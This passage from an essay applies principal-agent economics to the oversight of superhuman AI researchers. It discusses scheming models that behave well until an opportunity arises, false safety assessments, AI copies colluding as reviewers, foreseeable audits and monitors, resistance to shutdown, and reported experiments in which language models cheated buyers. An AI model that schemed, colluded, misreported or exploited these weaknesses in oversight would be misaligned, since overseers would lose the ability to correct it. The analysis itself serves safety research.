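Repeating the experiment with stronger models would show how this value changes as the AI improves. If it held steady over several generations of models, that would be some reason to expect experts to remain useful for a while after AI overtakes them. If it shrank towards zero, as the chess results suggest it might, experts would have to be justified by something other than their help with the research. The experiment should also include agents with no overseer, because Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that both groups of overseers could make the agents' work worse.

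The experts might already have read the solution, which would give them an unfair advantage. Using unpublished papers, as Kirgis and colleagues did, would solve this. Testing three models on ten problems under three conditions (expert, non-expert and no human) would take 90 runs, though ten problems might be too few to detect a small difference. At $3,000 per run, the model use would cost $270,000, excluding GPUs and people. That is a modest sum for an AI company, and finding enough authors with unpublished papers and several days to spend on reviews would probably be harder than finding the money.

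Bowkis and colleagues also suggest instructing one agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and having an AI-assisted team try to find them. Comparing expert and non-expert teams on this task would show whether expertise helps people find deliberately hidden errors. The chess studies and the pooled experiments were not designed to test this.

Both experiments need someone who knows the right answer, so they can include only problems people have solved and errors people can recognise.

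## Which ways of managing experts depend on their honesty?

Managers often don't know the right answer and have nobody to ask. A hospital administrator with no medical training can't judge whether a surgeon chose the right operation. She can trust him, ask him how things are going, ask him to explain his reasons, rely on his professional training, or leave him to work in his own way. These compensating methods are easy to use, but they give her little protection against a surgeon who wants to mislead her.

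### Why expert leaders may supervise lightly

Goodall proposes that expert leaders will impose less rigid procedures, allow more autonomy and "use fewer surveillance measures". They know what the work requires, so they will probably trust people to do it. A generalist lacks this knowledge and is more likely to rely on managerial processes learned in training and from other managers. Goodall expects these controls to do harm, citing studies in which surveillance, rigid procedures and excessive monitoring were associated with lower creativity.

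Her proposition relies on a flattering picture of expert staff. She describes them as enjoying their work, building their identity around it, and caring more about their profession's opinion of them than their employer's. Some earlier scholars concluded that such people need little leadership, but Goodall and Bäker (2014) reject that conclusion in *A Theory Exploring How Expert Leaders Influence Performance in Knowledge-Intensive Organizations*.

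The picture is probably fair to many surgeons and scientists, but people can enjoy their work without being honest about it. A scientist who loves her project has a good reason to exaggerate its prospects when the grant is up for renewal. Her enthusiasm makes her unlikely to be idle, but her goals may still differ from her manager's.

Even if Goodall's proposition is true, a generalist would be unwise to copy an expert leader in doing without formal checks. Without them, the expert can still notice when a colleague's results look wrong, but the generalist would have no other way to tell. An overseer of superhuman AI researchers would be closer to the generalist's position, however good she was at research.

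### What a false report would do

Suppose the administrator delegates the choice of new equipment to the surgeon. She learns little beyond what he bought. He might say that a scanner was the best value when he really wanted it for his own research, but the lie would change nothing, because she had already agreed to accept his choice. She loses the difference in value between the scanner he chose and the one she would have chosen with his knowledge. Delegation therefore depends less on his honesty than on his goals, and his lies would do her no harm if he wanted exactly what she wants.

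Asking for reports of progress and mistakes depends much more on honesty. The surgeon can tell his manager things that nobody else would, such as that he nearly cut an artery and the patient never knew. If he is honest, she can change the procedure before somebody dies. If he isn't, his best strategy is probably to admit two small mistakes and leave out the serious one, since a report with no mistakes would look suspicious. She would then leave the dangerous procedure in place and might even praise him for his candour. She can also discourage honesty without meaning to, for example by ranking surgeons by the number of mistakes they report, because the most honest one may then come last.

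A plain explanation gives a non-expert something to compare with what she already knows. If a surgeon says an operation is urgent and then schedules it for next month, she can ask why. But she has to judge the explanation partly by whether it makes sense to her, and a false explanation can make more sense than the true one. The true reason for choosing an operation may take years of training to understand, whereas a surgeon who invents a reason can choose a simple one.

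An explanation can mislead without containing a lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate family of economic models in which people can withhold information but can't state anything false. A surgeon under this limit could still describe every advantage of an operation and never mention that most of his colleagues have stopped performing it. The administrator could check each sentence and still make the wrong decision.

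An administrator who relies on professional norms lets the profession do some of the judging. A surgeon's qualifications show that other surgeons once thought him competent, and his training may have left him with standards he would be ashamed to break. If Goodall is right that experts care most about their profession's opinion, that shame could be a strong motive. To get away with a false report, he also has to convince colleagues who know the field, which is harder than convincing an administrator. But colleagues see only some of his work, and they may share his bias. If all surgeons think hospitals spend too little on surgery, none of them will object when he overstates what his department needs.

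After the 2008 financial crisis, Khurana and Nohria suggested that a professional code for managers might have prevented some of the trouble. Goodall doubts it, partly because she doesn't think management is a profession in the way that medicine or law is. Both positions suggest that norms need a profession behind them, because a code has no force if nobody grew up with it and nobody would be embarrassed to break it.

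Unlike delegation, which concerns what the surgeon decides, autonomy concerns how he works. The administrator might set a goal of shorter waiting times, let him arrange the operating lists however he likes, and learn only the result he reports. If he reports that waiting times fell by a fifth, but achieved this by quietly removing difficult patients from the list, she has no record of his steps that would reveal it. Closer monitoring might have caught this, though it would also have made him somewhat less creative if the studies Goodall cites are right. How much autonomy she should give him therefore depends on how likely he is to do such a thing, which is hard for her to judge when she sees only his results.

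### How advice gets worse

Economists have worked out how much a manager loses when an expert's goals differ slightly from hers. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed adviser who sends a message to a decision-maker, who then chooses an action that affects them both. Lying carries no penalty, so the adviser will say whatever leads to the action he prefers, and the decision-maker knows this. The paper proves that the adviser therefore reveals only a range in which the truth lies. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof, and the theorem stands.

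The standard example is easiest to follow with money. Say that a surgeon's department needs *x* million pounds of equipment next year. The surgeon knows *x*, but the administrator knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She chooses a budget, *a*. Both of them dislike being far from their ideal, and the loss grows with the square of the distance:

administrator's loss = (a − x)²

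surgeon's loss = (a − (x + b))²

The surgeon's ideal budget is higher than hers by *b*, his bias. If *b* is 0.2, he wants £200,000 more than the department needs.

Suppose the surgeon always stated his true need and his manager always believed him. A surgeon who needed nothing would then do better by claiming to need £200,000, since he would get the budget he wanted. Wolitzky (2024) uses the same argument in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, to show that complete honesty can't last between two strategic people whose goals differ. If the surgeon and his manager had identical goals, complete honesty could last, because he would gain nothing by lying.

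A vaguer report can still be honest. With *b* at 0.2, the surgeon says "low" if the department needs less than £100,000 and "high" if it needs more. The administrator then sets the budget at the middle of the reported range, which is £50,000 for "low" and £550,000 for "high". A surgeon who needs exactly £100,000 would like £300,000, which is equally far from both budgets. If he needs less, he prefers the lower budget, so he has no reason to lie. The report is honest only because it is so coarse that he can't get a little extra by exaggerating, and the higher budget is more than even he wants.

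With a smaller bias, the surgeon can use more messages. When the bias is 0.05, there are three: one for needs up to £133,000, one for needs between £133,000 and £467,000, and one for needs between £467,000 and £1 million. Each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so the administrator learns least about the most expensive needs.

Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, sets out the general solution. The number of messages, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The administrator's average loss from each way of deciding is:

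acting uninformed = 1/12

following the best advice = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

delegating = b²

If she acts uninformed, she always sets the budget at £500,000. If she delegates, the surgeon chooses *x* + *b*, so the budget is always wrong for her by exactly *b*. The formula for advice assumes that they settle on the most informative set of messages that can be sustained. This is optimistic, because the surgeon can always talk nonsense and she can ignore him. Crawford and Sobel gave informal reasons for expecting the most informative outcome, and Wolitzky notes that later work provides some formal support for those reasons.

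| Possible needs (£ million) | Bias, b | Messages, N | Loss if uninformed | Loss with best advice | Loss if delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.09 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.173 | 0.09 |

When the bias is 0.05, advice removes about four fifths of the loss from ignorance, and delegation removes 97 per cent. When it is 0.2, advice removes only about a quarter. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the surgeon can't credibly say anything, but the administrator should still let him decide until it reaches about 0.289. Above that, she does better to guess.

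In this example, delegating is better whenever the surgeon's advice is useful at all. An administrator who takes advice can correct for the surgeon's bias, but his vagueness does more harm than the bias would have. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, extended the comparison beyond this example and found that a manager should delegate as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to her uncertainty.

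The square root of a loss gives the typical size of the mistake. An uninformed administrator's loss is 1/12, and its square root is about 0.289, so she is typically wrong by about £289,000. She should therefore delegate rather than guess if the surgeon's bias is smaller than her own typical mistake. That rule seems sensible even for managers who don't use formulas.

### Keeping the final say

Delegation brings these benefits only if the administrator leaves the decision to the surgeon. When he asks for £650,000 and she knows that his bias is £50,000, she will be tempted to give him £600,000. If he expects her to do that, he will ask for more, and she will again get only vague advice from him.

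Even a right of refusal can make things worse. Suppose the manager can reject the surgeon's request and set the budget at £500,000 instead. His department needs £520,000, but he would like £570,000. If he asks for £570,000, she can work out the true need and will refuse, because £500,000 is closer to that need. If he asks for £610,000, she will infer a need of £560,000 and accept. The veto gives him a reason to exaggerate that he wouldn't have had if she had promised to pay whatever he asked, and she can no longer find the true need by subtracting £50,000. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the manager worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

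This matters for AI oversight because an overseer's main power is to accept or reject what the AI proposes. Dessein's result doesn't mean that she should give up this power, since people worry that superhuman AI researchers will have an extreme conflict of interest. However, her veto is useful only if she sometimes disagrees with the AI.

A limit on spending works better than a veto in the standard example. The administrator lets the surgeon choose any budget up to £1 million minus his bias. Her average loss is then:

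delegating with a limit = b² − (4/3)b³

With a bias of 0.3, the limit is £700,000 and the loss is 0.054, compared with 0.083 for guessing and 0.09 for unlimited delegation. So a limit can make delegation better than guessing when the bias is moderately large. But she has to know the surgeon's objective to set the limit, as Ottaviani points out. If she thinks his bias is 0.1, she will set it at £900,000. If his bias is really 0.5, her average loss will be about 0.14, well above the 0.083 from guessing.

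### Partly honest experts and trusting managers

Real people are often more honest than Crawford and Sobel's adviser and more trusting than their decision-maker. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, allow for both. In one version of their model, lying has a cost for the adviser, perhaps because of his conscience, the work of faking evidence or the law. Suppose that the surgeon's cost is *k* times the square of the lie. If no need is too large to be believable, he will overstate every need by the same amount:

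exaggeration = b/k

The administrator can subtract this amount and recover the exact truth. If the surgeon's bias is £200,000 and *k* is 4, he adds £50,000 to every request. She can therefore learn everything he knows even if he only moderately dislikes lying, provided that she knows how strong his dislike is. If it is weaker than she thinks, she will subtract too little every time and never discover the error from his reports. Kartik and colleagues add that when the possible needs do have an upper limit, she can recover the exact truth only if the need is below some threshold.

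This is probably the best formal case for professional norms. Norms are useful even if they don't make surgeons completely honest, as long as they make lying uncomfortable enough, and to a similar degree for most surgeons, that an experienced administrator can learn how much to discount what surgeons say.

A trusting administrator does worse. If the surgeon knows that she will pay whatever he says the department needs, he states his own ideal, and her loss is *b*², the same as if she had delegated. If he can't tell trusting administrators from sceptical ones, he exaggerates more. Ottaviani calculates that when a share *p* of administrators are sceptical, the surgeon adds *b*/(1 − *p*) to the true need. With a bias of £50,000 and half of the administrators sceptical, he adds £100,000. The sceptical ones subtract this and set the right budget, while the trusting ones overpay by £100,000, twice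 as much as if all administrators were trusting.

Kartik and colleagues see something similar in finance and universities, where analysts issue optimistic recommendations that deceive some investors and academics write inflated references for their students. An employer who has read hundreds of references knows that "very good" may mean "ordinary", but a new employer takes it literally. An overseer would have to learn the equivalent conventions for an AI researcher's reports, which she could do only by comparing many reports with the truth.

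A manager can sometimes get an honest answer by changing the question. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who has two goods and wants the customer to buy one but doesn't care which. The customer can't believe the seller's praise, because the seller would praise anything. But the seller has no reason to lie about which good is better. If each good's value and the customer's alternative are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, this comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. Similarly, an administrator might ask a surgeon which of two machines would help patients more, rather than whether the hospital should buy one.

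Using this method for research proposals would require the expert to be indifferent between the options. Wolitzky doubts that an expert with even a slight preference would still answer honestly. A surgeon who wants a particular machine for his own research will say that it is the better one, and the administrator may not know that he wants it.

### When the gap in knowledge widens

In the last row of the table, the administrator is twice as uncertain. The department might now need anything up to £2 million, while the surgeon's bias is still £300,000. The loss from guessing has quadrupled to 0.333, but the loss from delegating is still 0.09. She should therefore let the surgeon decide, although she should have overruled him when she knew more. His advice is also useful again, but asking for it is still worse than delegating.

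The gap can also widen because the expert learns more. Ottaviani considers an adviser who has the right figure with probability *t* and otherwise has a random one, without knowing which. Let *L* be the width of the range of possible needs. The administrator should delegate rather than guess if:

b < 0.289 × L × t

When the range is £1 million, delegating to a surgeon who is right half the time is worthwhile if the surgeon's bias is no more than £144,000. The limit is twice that for a surgeon who is always right. By this reasoning, a superhuman AI researcher looks like an excellent candidate for delegation. It would know a great deal (high *t*) about questions on which its overseer was very uncertain (large *L*), so she could gain from delegating even if its bias were large.

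But in this calculation the uncertainty doubled while the bias stayed the same. If the bias had also doubled, to £600,000, the loss from delegating would have been 0.36, again worse than guessing. A harder job may well give an expert more room to pursue his own goals, as a surgeon has more room when designing a new hospital than when choosing gloves. A wider gap favours delegation only if the bias grows more slowly than the uncertainty.

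The administrator also has to know roughly what the bias is. If she doesn't, her expected loss from delegating is the average of *b*², and a small chance of a very large bias can account for most of it. Suppose needs range up to £2 million, and 97 per cent of surgeons have a bias of £300,000 but 3 per cent have one of £3 million. The average bias is about £380,000. Using that figure in the formula, she would expect a loss of about 0.15 and would delegate. The true average loss is about 0.36, so she should guess instead.

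She could reduce the danger by refusing to pay more than £2 million, since no department can need more than that. Guessing would then be the better choice only if the share with the large bias reached about 20 per cent, rather than 3 per cent. This is an argument for banning actions that could never be right, such as an AI researcher copying itself to outside computers, but such a ban can't catch a false safety assessment.

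Administrators can usually make a fair guess at a surgeon's bias because they have dealt with many surgeons. Most surgeons want more equipment and staff, and very few want anything that would ruin the hospital. Nobody has such experience with superhuman AI researchers. Their bias might be tiny or larger than any person's, and the case for delegating to them depends on how large it is. An overseer can't find out by asking, because a system with a large bias would have good reason to report a small one.

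## Which ways of managing experts allow for self-interest, and what do they need instead?

An administrator who can't find out what a surgeon wants can still try to make sure the surgeon doesn't gain by cheating. People who buy expert services often do this. For example, a warranty costs a garage money when a repair fails, whether or not the mechanic is honest. Such methods can work without honest staff, but each has some other requirement.

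| Method | How an administrator might use it | What it needs in place of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The surgeon pays when an operation fails | Failures that show in time, and a surgeon with enough to lose |
| Verification | She checks that he fitted the implant he billed for | A way to see what he did, and some idea of what the patient needed |
| Reputation | She sends patients to surgeons with good records | Failures that become known, and a surgeon who wants future patients |
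| Competition | She invites several surgeons to bid for the work | The ability to tell a good offer from a bad one |
| Second opinion or peer review | Another surgeon reviews the case | A reviewer who doesn't collude or make the same mistakes |
| Pay by outcome | He earns a bonus when patients recover | A measure of recovery that he can't fake and that covers what matters |
| Audit | An outsider examines some of his cases in detail | Checks he can't foresee, and a penalty he cares about |

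An audit can fail because the surgeon has too little to lose. Suppose that a false claim earns him £10,000 if nobody notices, and that audits catch one false claim in ten. If he has to give up the money and pay a fine as well, the fine deters him only if:

fine > gain × (1 − chance of detection) / chance of detection

Here the fine would have to exceed £90,000. If audits caught only one false claim in 100, it would have to exceed £990,000, and a surgeon who owns £200,000 can't pay that.

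Some methods also give buyers information in advance. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, notes that offering a warranty can signal quality that buyers can't observe. A garage whose repairs last can offer one cheaply.

### An experiment with 936 buyers and sellers

Car repairs and medical treatments are often credence goods, services whose quality the buyer can't judge even after receiving them. A driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair may never learn whether a cheaper one would have worked. A dishonest garage can do too little (undertreatment), do too much (overtreatment) or charge for work it didn't do (overcharging).

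Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 students trade in a simplified market of this kind. In each of 16 rounds, every buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or major. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and solved only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the buyer. Sellers posted a price for each treatment, and buyers decided whether to trade without knowing which one they needed. A student who didn't trade got 1.6 points.

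Economic theory predicts that this market will collapse if sellers care only about money. They will always provide the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. A buyer who expects this has an even chance of a cure, worth 5 points on average, and so won't pay more than 3. But a seller who charges 3 earns only 1 point, less than she gets by not trading.

Dulleck and colleagues then added four safeguards in every combination. Under liability, sellers had to provide a treatment that solved the problem. Under verification, they could charge only for the treatment they had provided. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and with competition, each buyer could choose among four sellers after seeing their prices. The table gives the results for eight of the 16 combinations.

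| Safeguards | Buyers who traded | Major problems undertreated | Overcharging when possible | Potential gains from trade achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Verification | 50% | 60% | impossible | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | impossible | 75% | 84% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 79% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 62% | 14% |
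| Verification, reputation and competition | 93% | 36% | impossible | 46% |
| Liability and competition | 99% | impossible | 70% | 92% |

Liability was the only safeguard that by itself made a large difference to the gains from trade. But the experiment's software enforced it, so a seller couldn't undertreat even if she was willing to pay damages. The result shows how valuable it is to rule out bad work, but it is little evidence of whether the threat of a lawsuit would do so. Dulleck and colleagues point out that strict liability is hard to impose in real markets. A court often can't verify the outcome of a treatment, such as whether a patient is still in pain, and the outcome may depend on what the patient did.

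Verification, which is what a driver does when she asks to see her old brake pad, had almost no effect in the experiment, even though the sellers had no way to fake the evidence. Two of the researchers, Dulleck and Kerschbamer, had suggested in 2006 that mechanics leave replaced parts in the customer's boot.

In theory, a seller has no reason to provide the wrong treatment if she earns the same on both. For example, she earns 4 points either way if she charges 6 for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one. But sellers posted equal margins like these only about 4 per cent of the time. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which earned them 4 points for the cheap treatment and 2 for the expensive one.

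Even sellers who set equal margins gave the expensive treatment to about 40 per cent of the buyers who needed only the cheap one. Many of these sellers charged 4 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. They earned 2 points either way, but the buyer was left with 6 points after the cheap treatment and 2 after the expensive one. Dulleck and colleagues think some sellers disliked earning less than their customers. Paying experts the same whatever they recommend therefore removes their financial motive for cheating, but not any others they may have.

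Reputation led more buyers to trade and reduced overcharging, but sellers undertreated buyers about as often with it as without it. The buyers would still have earned more by staying out of the market. Huck, Lünser and Tyran had found much larger benefits from reputation in a similar market where buyers always discovered cheating. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because a buyer with a minor problem in the credence-goods market couldn't tell whether the seller would have treated a major one properly.

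Competition lowered prices by about two points without improving treatment. Undertreatment was more common with competition, at 73 per cent, but this difference could be due to chance. The students traded in groups of eight, and most of the 16 combinations had only six groups, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects. The weaker methods did better together. Adding reputation and competition to verification cut undertreatment from 60 to 36 per cent.

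Even in the market without safeguards, 27 per cent of sellers provided the right treatment in every round. About as many, 13 out of 48, provided the cheap treatment every time. An administrator would want to know which kind of surgeon she has, but these sellers were students playing for about 14 euros each, and the proportions might be quite different when more is at stake.

### Garages and doctors

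Experts outside the laboratory seem to cheat in the same ways. According to Dulleck and colleagues, Schneider's 2006 field study of car repairs found unnecessary work, neglect of urgent defects and bills for parts that the garage hadn't supplied. They also cite a study of Japanese doctors who both prescribe and sell drugs, which found that prescriptions depended on the doctors' profit on each drug, even after allowing for the patients' health. In a Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This may be because surgeons recommend fewer needless operations to people who would notice, though doctors' families may also be healthier.

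These findings offer some support for pay by outcome, because they suggest that experts respond to what they are paid for. But choosing what to pay for is difficult. A fee for each operation leads surgeons to operate more, and a bonus for each recovery might lead them to avoid the sickest patients.

A second opinion can separate the person who recommends a treatment from the person who profits from it. Dulleck and colleagues cite a study of coronary artery disease in which treatment cost more when the same doctors recommended and provided it. But their patients sometimes had better results, presumably because those doctors knew more about the case. An independent reviewer may be both less biased and less well informed, as the NIH grant reviewers from outside an applicant's field were.

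Reputation may work better when customers share what they know. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) summarises a field experiment on repairs by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, which found that online ratings improved customers' outcomes but giving customers the chance to diagnose the problem themselves did not. If that result generalises, a hospital administrator would gain more from patients' experiences than from reading about surgery.

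### Language models as sellers

Erlei also ran one-shot versions of the credence-goods market with language models in some of the roles. When models were both buyers and sellers, no trade succeeded in markets without liability. The sellers set aggressive prices and consistently planned to cheat, and the buyers didn't trust them. Instructing the sellers to care about the buyers' welfare made them less dishonest. Humans did much better in the same conditions, because more sellers were honest and more buyers trusted them.

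The most worrying result for an overseer comes from models that had data from earlier trades between people. Under verification, these models set sensible prices, which attracted more human buyers, but then undertreated them on a large scale, so the buyers would have been better off if the prices had not attracted them.

Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to a model and choose its objective. Most who did so chose to maximise either the total gains from trade or their own profit. When buyers could see the chosen objective, the market became highly efficient even without liability or verification, because buyers avoided models set to maximise the seller's profit. When sellers could hide the objective, the efficiency gains disappeared.

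An overseer would find such a label extremely useful. But Erlei could show buyers the objective only because the sellers had picked it, and the goals an AI researcher acquires in training come with no label. The experiments also gave each seller only one chance to trade, so they don't test the effect of reputation. A model that cheats in a game whose instructions set out the profits may behave differently when doing research.

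### Which results of alignment research arrive in time?

The student buyers found out after each round whether their problem was solved. Some alignment research gives feedback nearly as quickly. If an AI researcher reports that a training method makes a model more honest, the overseer can have somebody rerun the method and test the resulting model on questions the AI researcher has never seen. If it reports that a new tool finds hidden flaws, she can try the tool on a model in which other people have planted a flaw. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) mentions a study in which researchers built deceptive agents to see whether safety measures would work on them.

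If an assessment that the next model isn't scheming is wrong, the first clear sign could be the harm itself, because a scheming model might behave perfectly until it had an opportunity worth taking. Liability, reputation and pay by outcome all depend on the outcome, so they can't help an overseer decide today whether to accept the assessment. Releasing the model to a few users first would reveal ordinary faults before they did much harm, but a scheming model could wait for the full release.

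The overseer might instead rely on the AI researcher's record. If it has done 1,000 tasks with checkable answers and got them all right, that is good evidence of its ability but weaker evidence of its honesty, because a strategic system planning one large deception would also get the small tasks right. Economists predicted that reputation wouldn't improve behaviour in the students' market for a related reason. Everyone knew that round 16 was the last, so a selfish seller had no reason to behave well in it. Buyers would expect her to cheat in round 16 whatever she did in round 15, so she had no reason to behave well in round 15 either, and so on back to the first round. People are less consistent than this, but an AI researcher that expected one false assessment to put it beyond human control would be in the same position as a seller in round 16.

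Even when results arrive quickly, pay by outcome can also fail because the terms leave out some of what the buyer wants. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the goals people give AI systems to contracts that don't provide for every contingency, such as a contract for peas that doesn't cover rotten ones. A farmer who delivers rotten peas knows the buyer didn't want them, and a court would know too. An overseer who rewards an AI researcher for each flaw it finds in a model probably also wants the flaws to be important and to have existed before the AI started looking. She can add these conditions, but an AI that is better at research than she is may think of a gap she hasn't.

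### What does an AI system have to lose?

A surgeon can lose money, his licence, his friends' respect and, in extreme cases, his freedom. Kolt, a law professor, argues that none of these threats carries over easily to AI agents. They don't by default value money or liberty, and they may not care about their reputation. A developer could build agents that cared about these things, but Kolt thinks this might backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with every client, and one that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

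Kolt also thinks that incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who harms the shareholders usually lacks the right motives, whereas an AI agent that gives a customer false information usually lacks competence, which a bonus would not fix. This seems right about the customer-service agents in his example, but superhuman AI researchers are competent by definition, so their motives would be the main remaining concern.

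A strategic AI researcher would have something to lose, though, because almost any long-term goal is easier to pursue with computing time, access to data and permission to keep working. The overseer could threaten to take these away. The earlier formula for the fine applies to this threat too. If a successful deception would gain the AI far more than its position is worth, losing the position is too small a penalty unless detection is nearly certain. The position may also be worth little, because developers often replace a model within a year and a system that expects to be replaced soon has little to lose.

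A hospital can fine or dismiss a surgeon it catches cheating, but a developer can change an AI model's motives by retraining it until the cheating stops. Retraining doesn't depend on the model fearing punishment, but the developer still has to catch the cheating, and the model may continue to cheat in cases the developer can't recognise.

The company that builds the AI has plenty to lose. Laws that made it pay for harm would give it a good reason to employ careful overseers and to delay doubtful releases. But the overseers would still need a way to know which assessments to doubt. And if the harm is great enough, the company, like the surgeon with £200,000, will be able to pay for only a small part of it.

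### Are copies of one model independent reviewers?

A second opinion is cheap when the reviewer is an AI, and an overseer could easily ask for fifty. Their value depends on whether the reviewers miss the same flaws. Say that each reviewer misses 20 per cent of serious flaws. If they miss them independently, the share that all of them miss is:

share missed = 0.2 ^ number of reviewers

If each reviewer independently misses 20 per cent of flaws, three reviewers together would miss 0.8 per cent. But suppose that, because they learned from the same data, all the reviewers miss the same 10 per cent of flaws, which is half of what each one misses. Three reviewers would then miss slightly over 10 per cent, and fifty would do hardly any better.

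Copies of one model are the extreme case. Their outputs vary randomly between runs, so asking two copies will catch some careless errors. But if one copy hasn't learned to recognise a certain kind of bad argument, the other hasn't either. Using models from different companies should help, though they are less independent than their different names suggest. *Three Ceilings* cites an audit of 18 models from six families, which found that similar training had left them with hidden dependencies that make joint checking less reliable.

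Collusion is a separate danger, because reviewers may see a flaw and not report it. Two surgeons who want to cover for each other have to find out that they are both willing, and each risks being reported by the other. If a model had a hidden goal, its copies would presumably share it, and each could guess what the others would do without communicating.

An overseer could make collusion harder by rewarding a reviewer for each real fault it finds. The reviewer could report faults out of self-interest rather than honesty, like a criminal who informs on his partner for a shorter sentence. Reviewers with selfish, conflicting goals could therefore be more useful than reviewers who share a goal. But somebody has to decide which faults are real, or the overseer will reward reviewers for inventing them.

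Kolt calls the use of AI agents to monitor other AI agents promising but potentially perilous. The monitors can have the same faults as the agents they watch, and people who know about the monitors may trust the agents more. A failure would then affect more people than it would without the monitors.

### Checks that an AI researcher can't foresee

In some ways an AI researcher is much easier to audit than a surgeon. Kolt points out that developers can make AI agents keep detailed records of their activities, and can read the agents' intermediate reasoning and run experiments on them that nobody could run on a person. An overseer could give an AI the same task a hundred times, changing one detail each time, to see whether its conclusion changes when the truth would be inconvenient. If the AI remembers nothing between runs, it can't compare them to work out which were tests.

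She could also have someone repeat an experiment and check whether the new numbers match the reported ones. A generalist could do this because it doesn't require judging what the numbers mean. It would probably be good at catching invented data but useless against a misleading interpretation of real data.

Random checks are best at catching experts who cheat often. If a surgeon makes 50 false claims a year and an auditor examines a random 1 per cent of all claims, the chance that at least one false claim comes up is:

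1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

A surgeon who makes only one false claim has a 1 per cent chance of being examined on it. An AI researcher with a serious hidden goal might also need to cheat only once, on the assessment that mattered most. If the overseer responds by examining every important assessment in full, the AI can foresee the check and prepare for it, so the examination has to be thorough enough to catch the cheating anyway.

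Even a surprise inspection depends on the inspector's skill. Accountants can audit other accountants because they know the same tricks. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who describe a "basic tautological challenge" in asking humans to monitor systems that exist to do better than humans. If the auditors are also AI systems, the overseer needs a reason to think they are independent of the researcher, which is the same problem she has with second opinions.

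### Does economic theory predict more trouble from abler agents?

Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. The surgeon who picks the hospital's equipment is an agent, and so is a garage. Most of the methods above are based on models of this relationship, so we can ask what those models predict when the agents become far more capable.

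In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson argues that principal-agent models don't predict disaster. Christiano fears that AI systems will pursue whatever people can easily measure, such as profits or fewer complaints, while some systems quietly seek influence of their own, until people lose control over the direction of society.

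Hanson objects that economists' models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, and so are as clever as an agent could be, yet these models typically find only modest losses. He thinks losses probably grow in proportion to what the agents achieve, in which case the principal still gains from having abler agents. If agents produce 100 and waste or keep 10, the principal gets 90. If abler agents produce 1,000 and waste or keep 100, the principal gets 900. He adds that a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers would probably gain from having cleverer ones. Hanson says anybody who thinks AI will be radically different should have to explain why.

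The self-interested adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model reasons without error, yet the administrator never does worse by listening to him than by guessing.

But this example also shows why the models may be a poor guide. The surgeon in it can only name a budget. If an economist leaves "forge the hospital's accounts" out of the surgeon's possible actions, the model will never predict forgery, however clever the surgeon is assumed to be. Most models of agency list every action in advance and assume that the principal knows the list. People who worry about superhuman AI mainly worry about actions that nobody has thought of, and a model that excludes such actions can't show that they are unlikely.

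The models also seldom include a principal who reasons much less well than the agent. Typically both reason perfectly, and the agent just has information the principal lacks. For example, the administrator who sets the surgeon's budget can work out exactly how the surgeon would behave at any level of need. A real overseer couldn't do that with a superhuman AI researcher. Assuming an infinitely clever agent therefore does less to account for superhuman AI than it might seem, because the models assume the principal is equally clever.

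Most models also assume that courts will enforce whatever the two sides agree to. This is reasonable for surgeons and for the AI systems of 2026, and it might stay reasonable if trustworthy AI systems helped with the enforcement. People might stop using AI they couldn't hold to an agreement, if they noticed the problem in time and their competitors stopped too.

Losses can also arise after the agent's job is done. A steward might keep 5 per cent of an estate's income each year, which is modest by the standards of the models. If he spends twenty years' worth on soldiers and seizes the estate, the owner loses everything, but a model of the steward's employment would include only the 5 per cent. Part of Christiano's story is like this, so ordinary losses from delegation don't rule it out.

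Hanson could fairly reply that no theory covers every combination of assumptions, and that people can dismiss any theory they dislike by finding a combination it leaves out. These gaps leave open whether abler agents will cause more trouble, because existing models don't cover that case. Some people who worry about AI deception also think the theory is relevant. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that scheming is a standard agency problem, and that AI researchers have invented new names for behaviour that economists had already defined.

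The most useful part of Hanson's essay for an overseer may be his list of what makes agents harder to manage. According to the research he surveys, managing agents is harder when more of their information and actions are hidden from the principal and from other agents, when information about outcomes is noisier, when the agents are more unusual, and when they can coordinate more easily. Hanson says that cleverness isn't on the list, all else equal. But all else probably wouldn't be equal for an AI researcher far better than its overseer. It would understand many things that she didn't, its most important results would be hard to check, and its copies might coordinate better than any group of surgeons. Hanson's list therefore gives some reason to expect more trouble with such a system, because of the conditions in which it would work.

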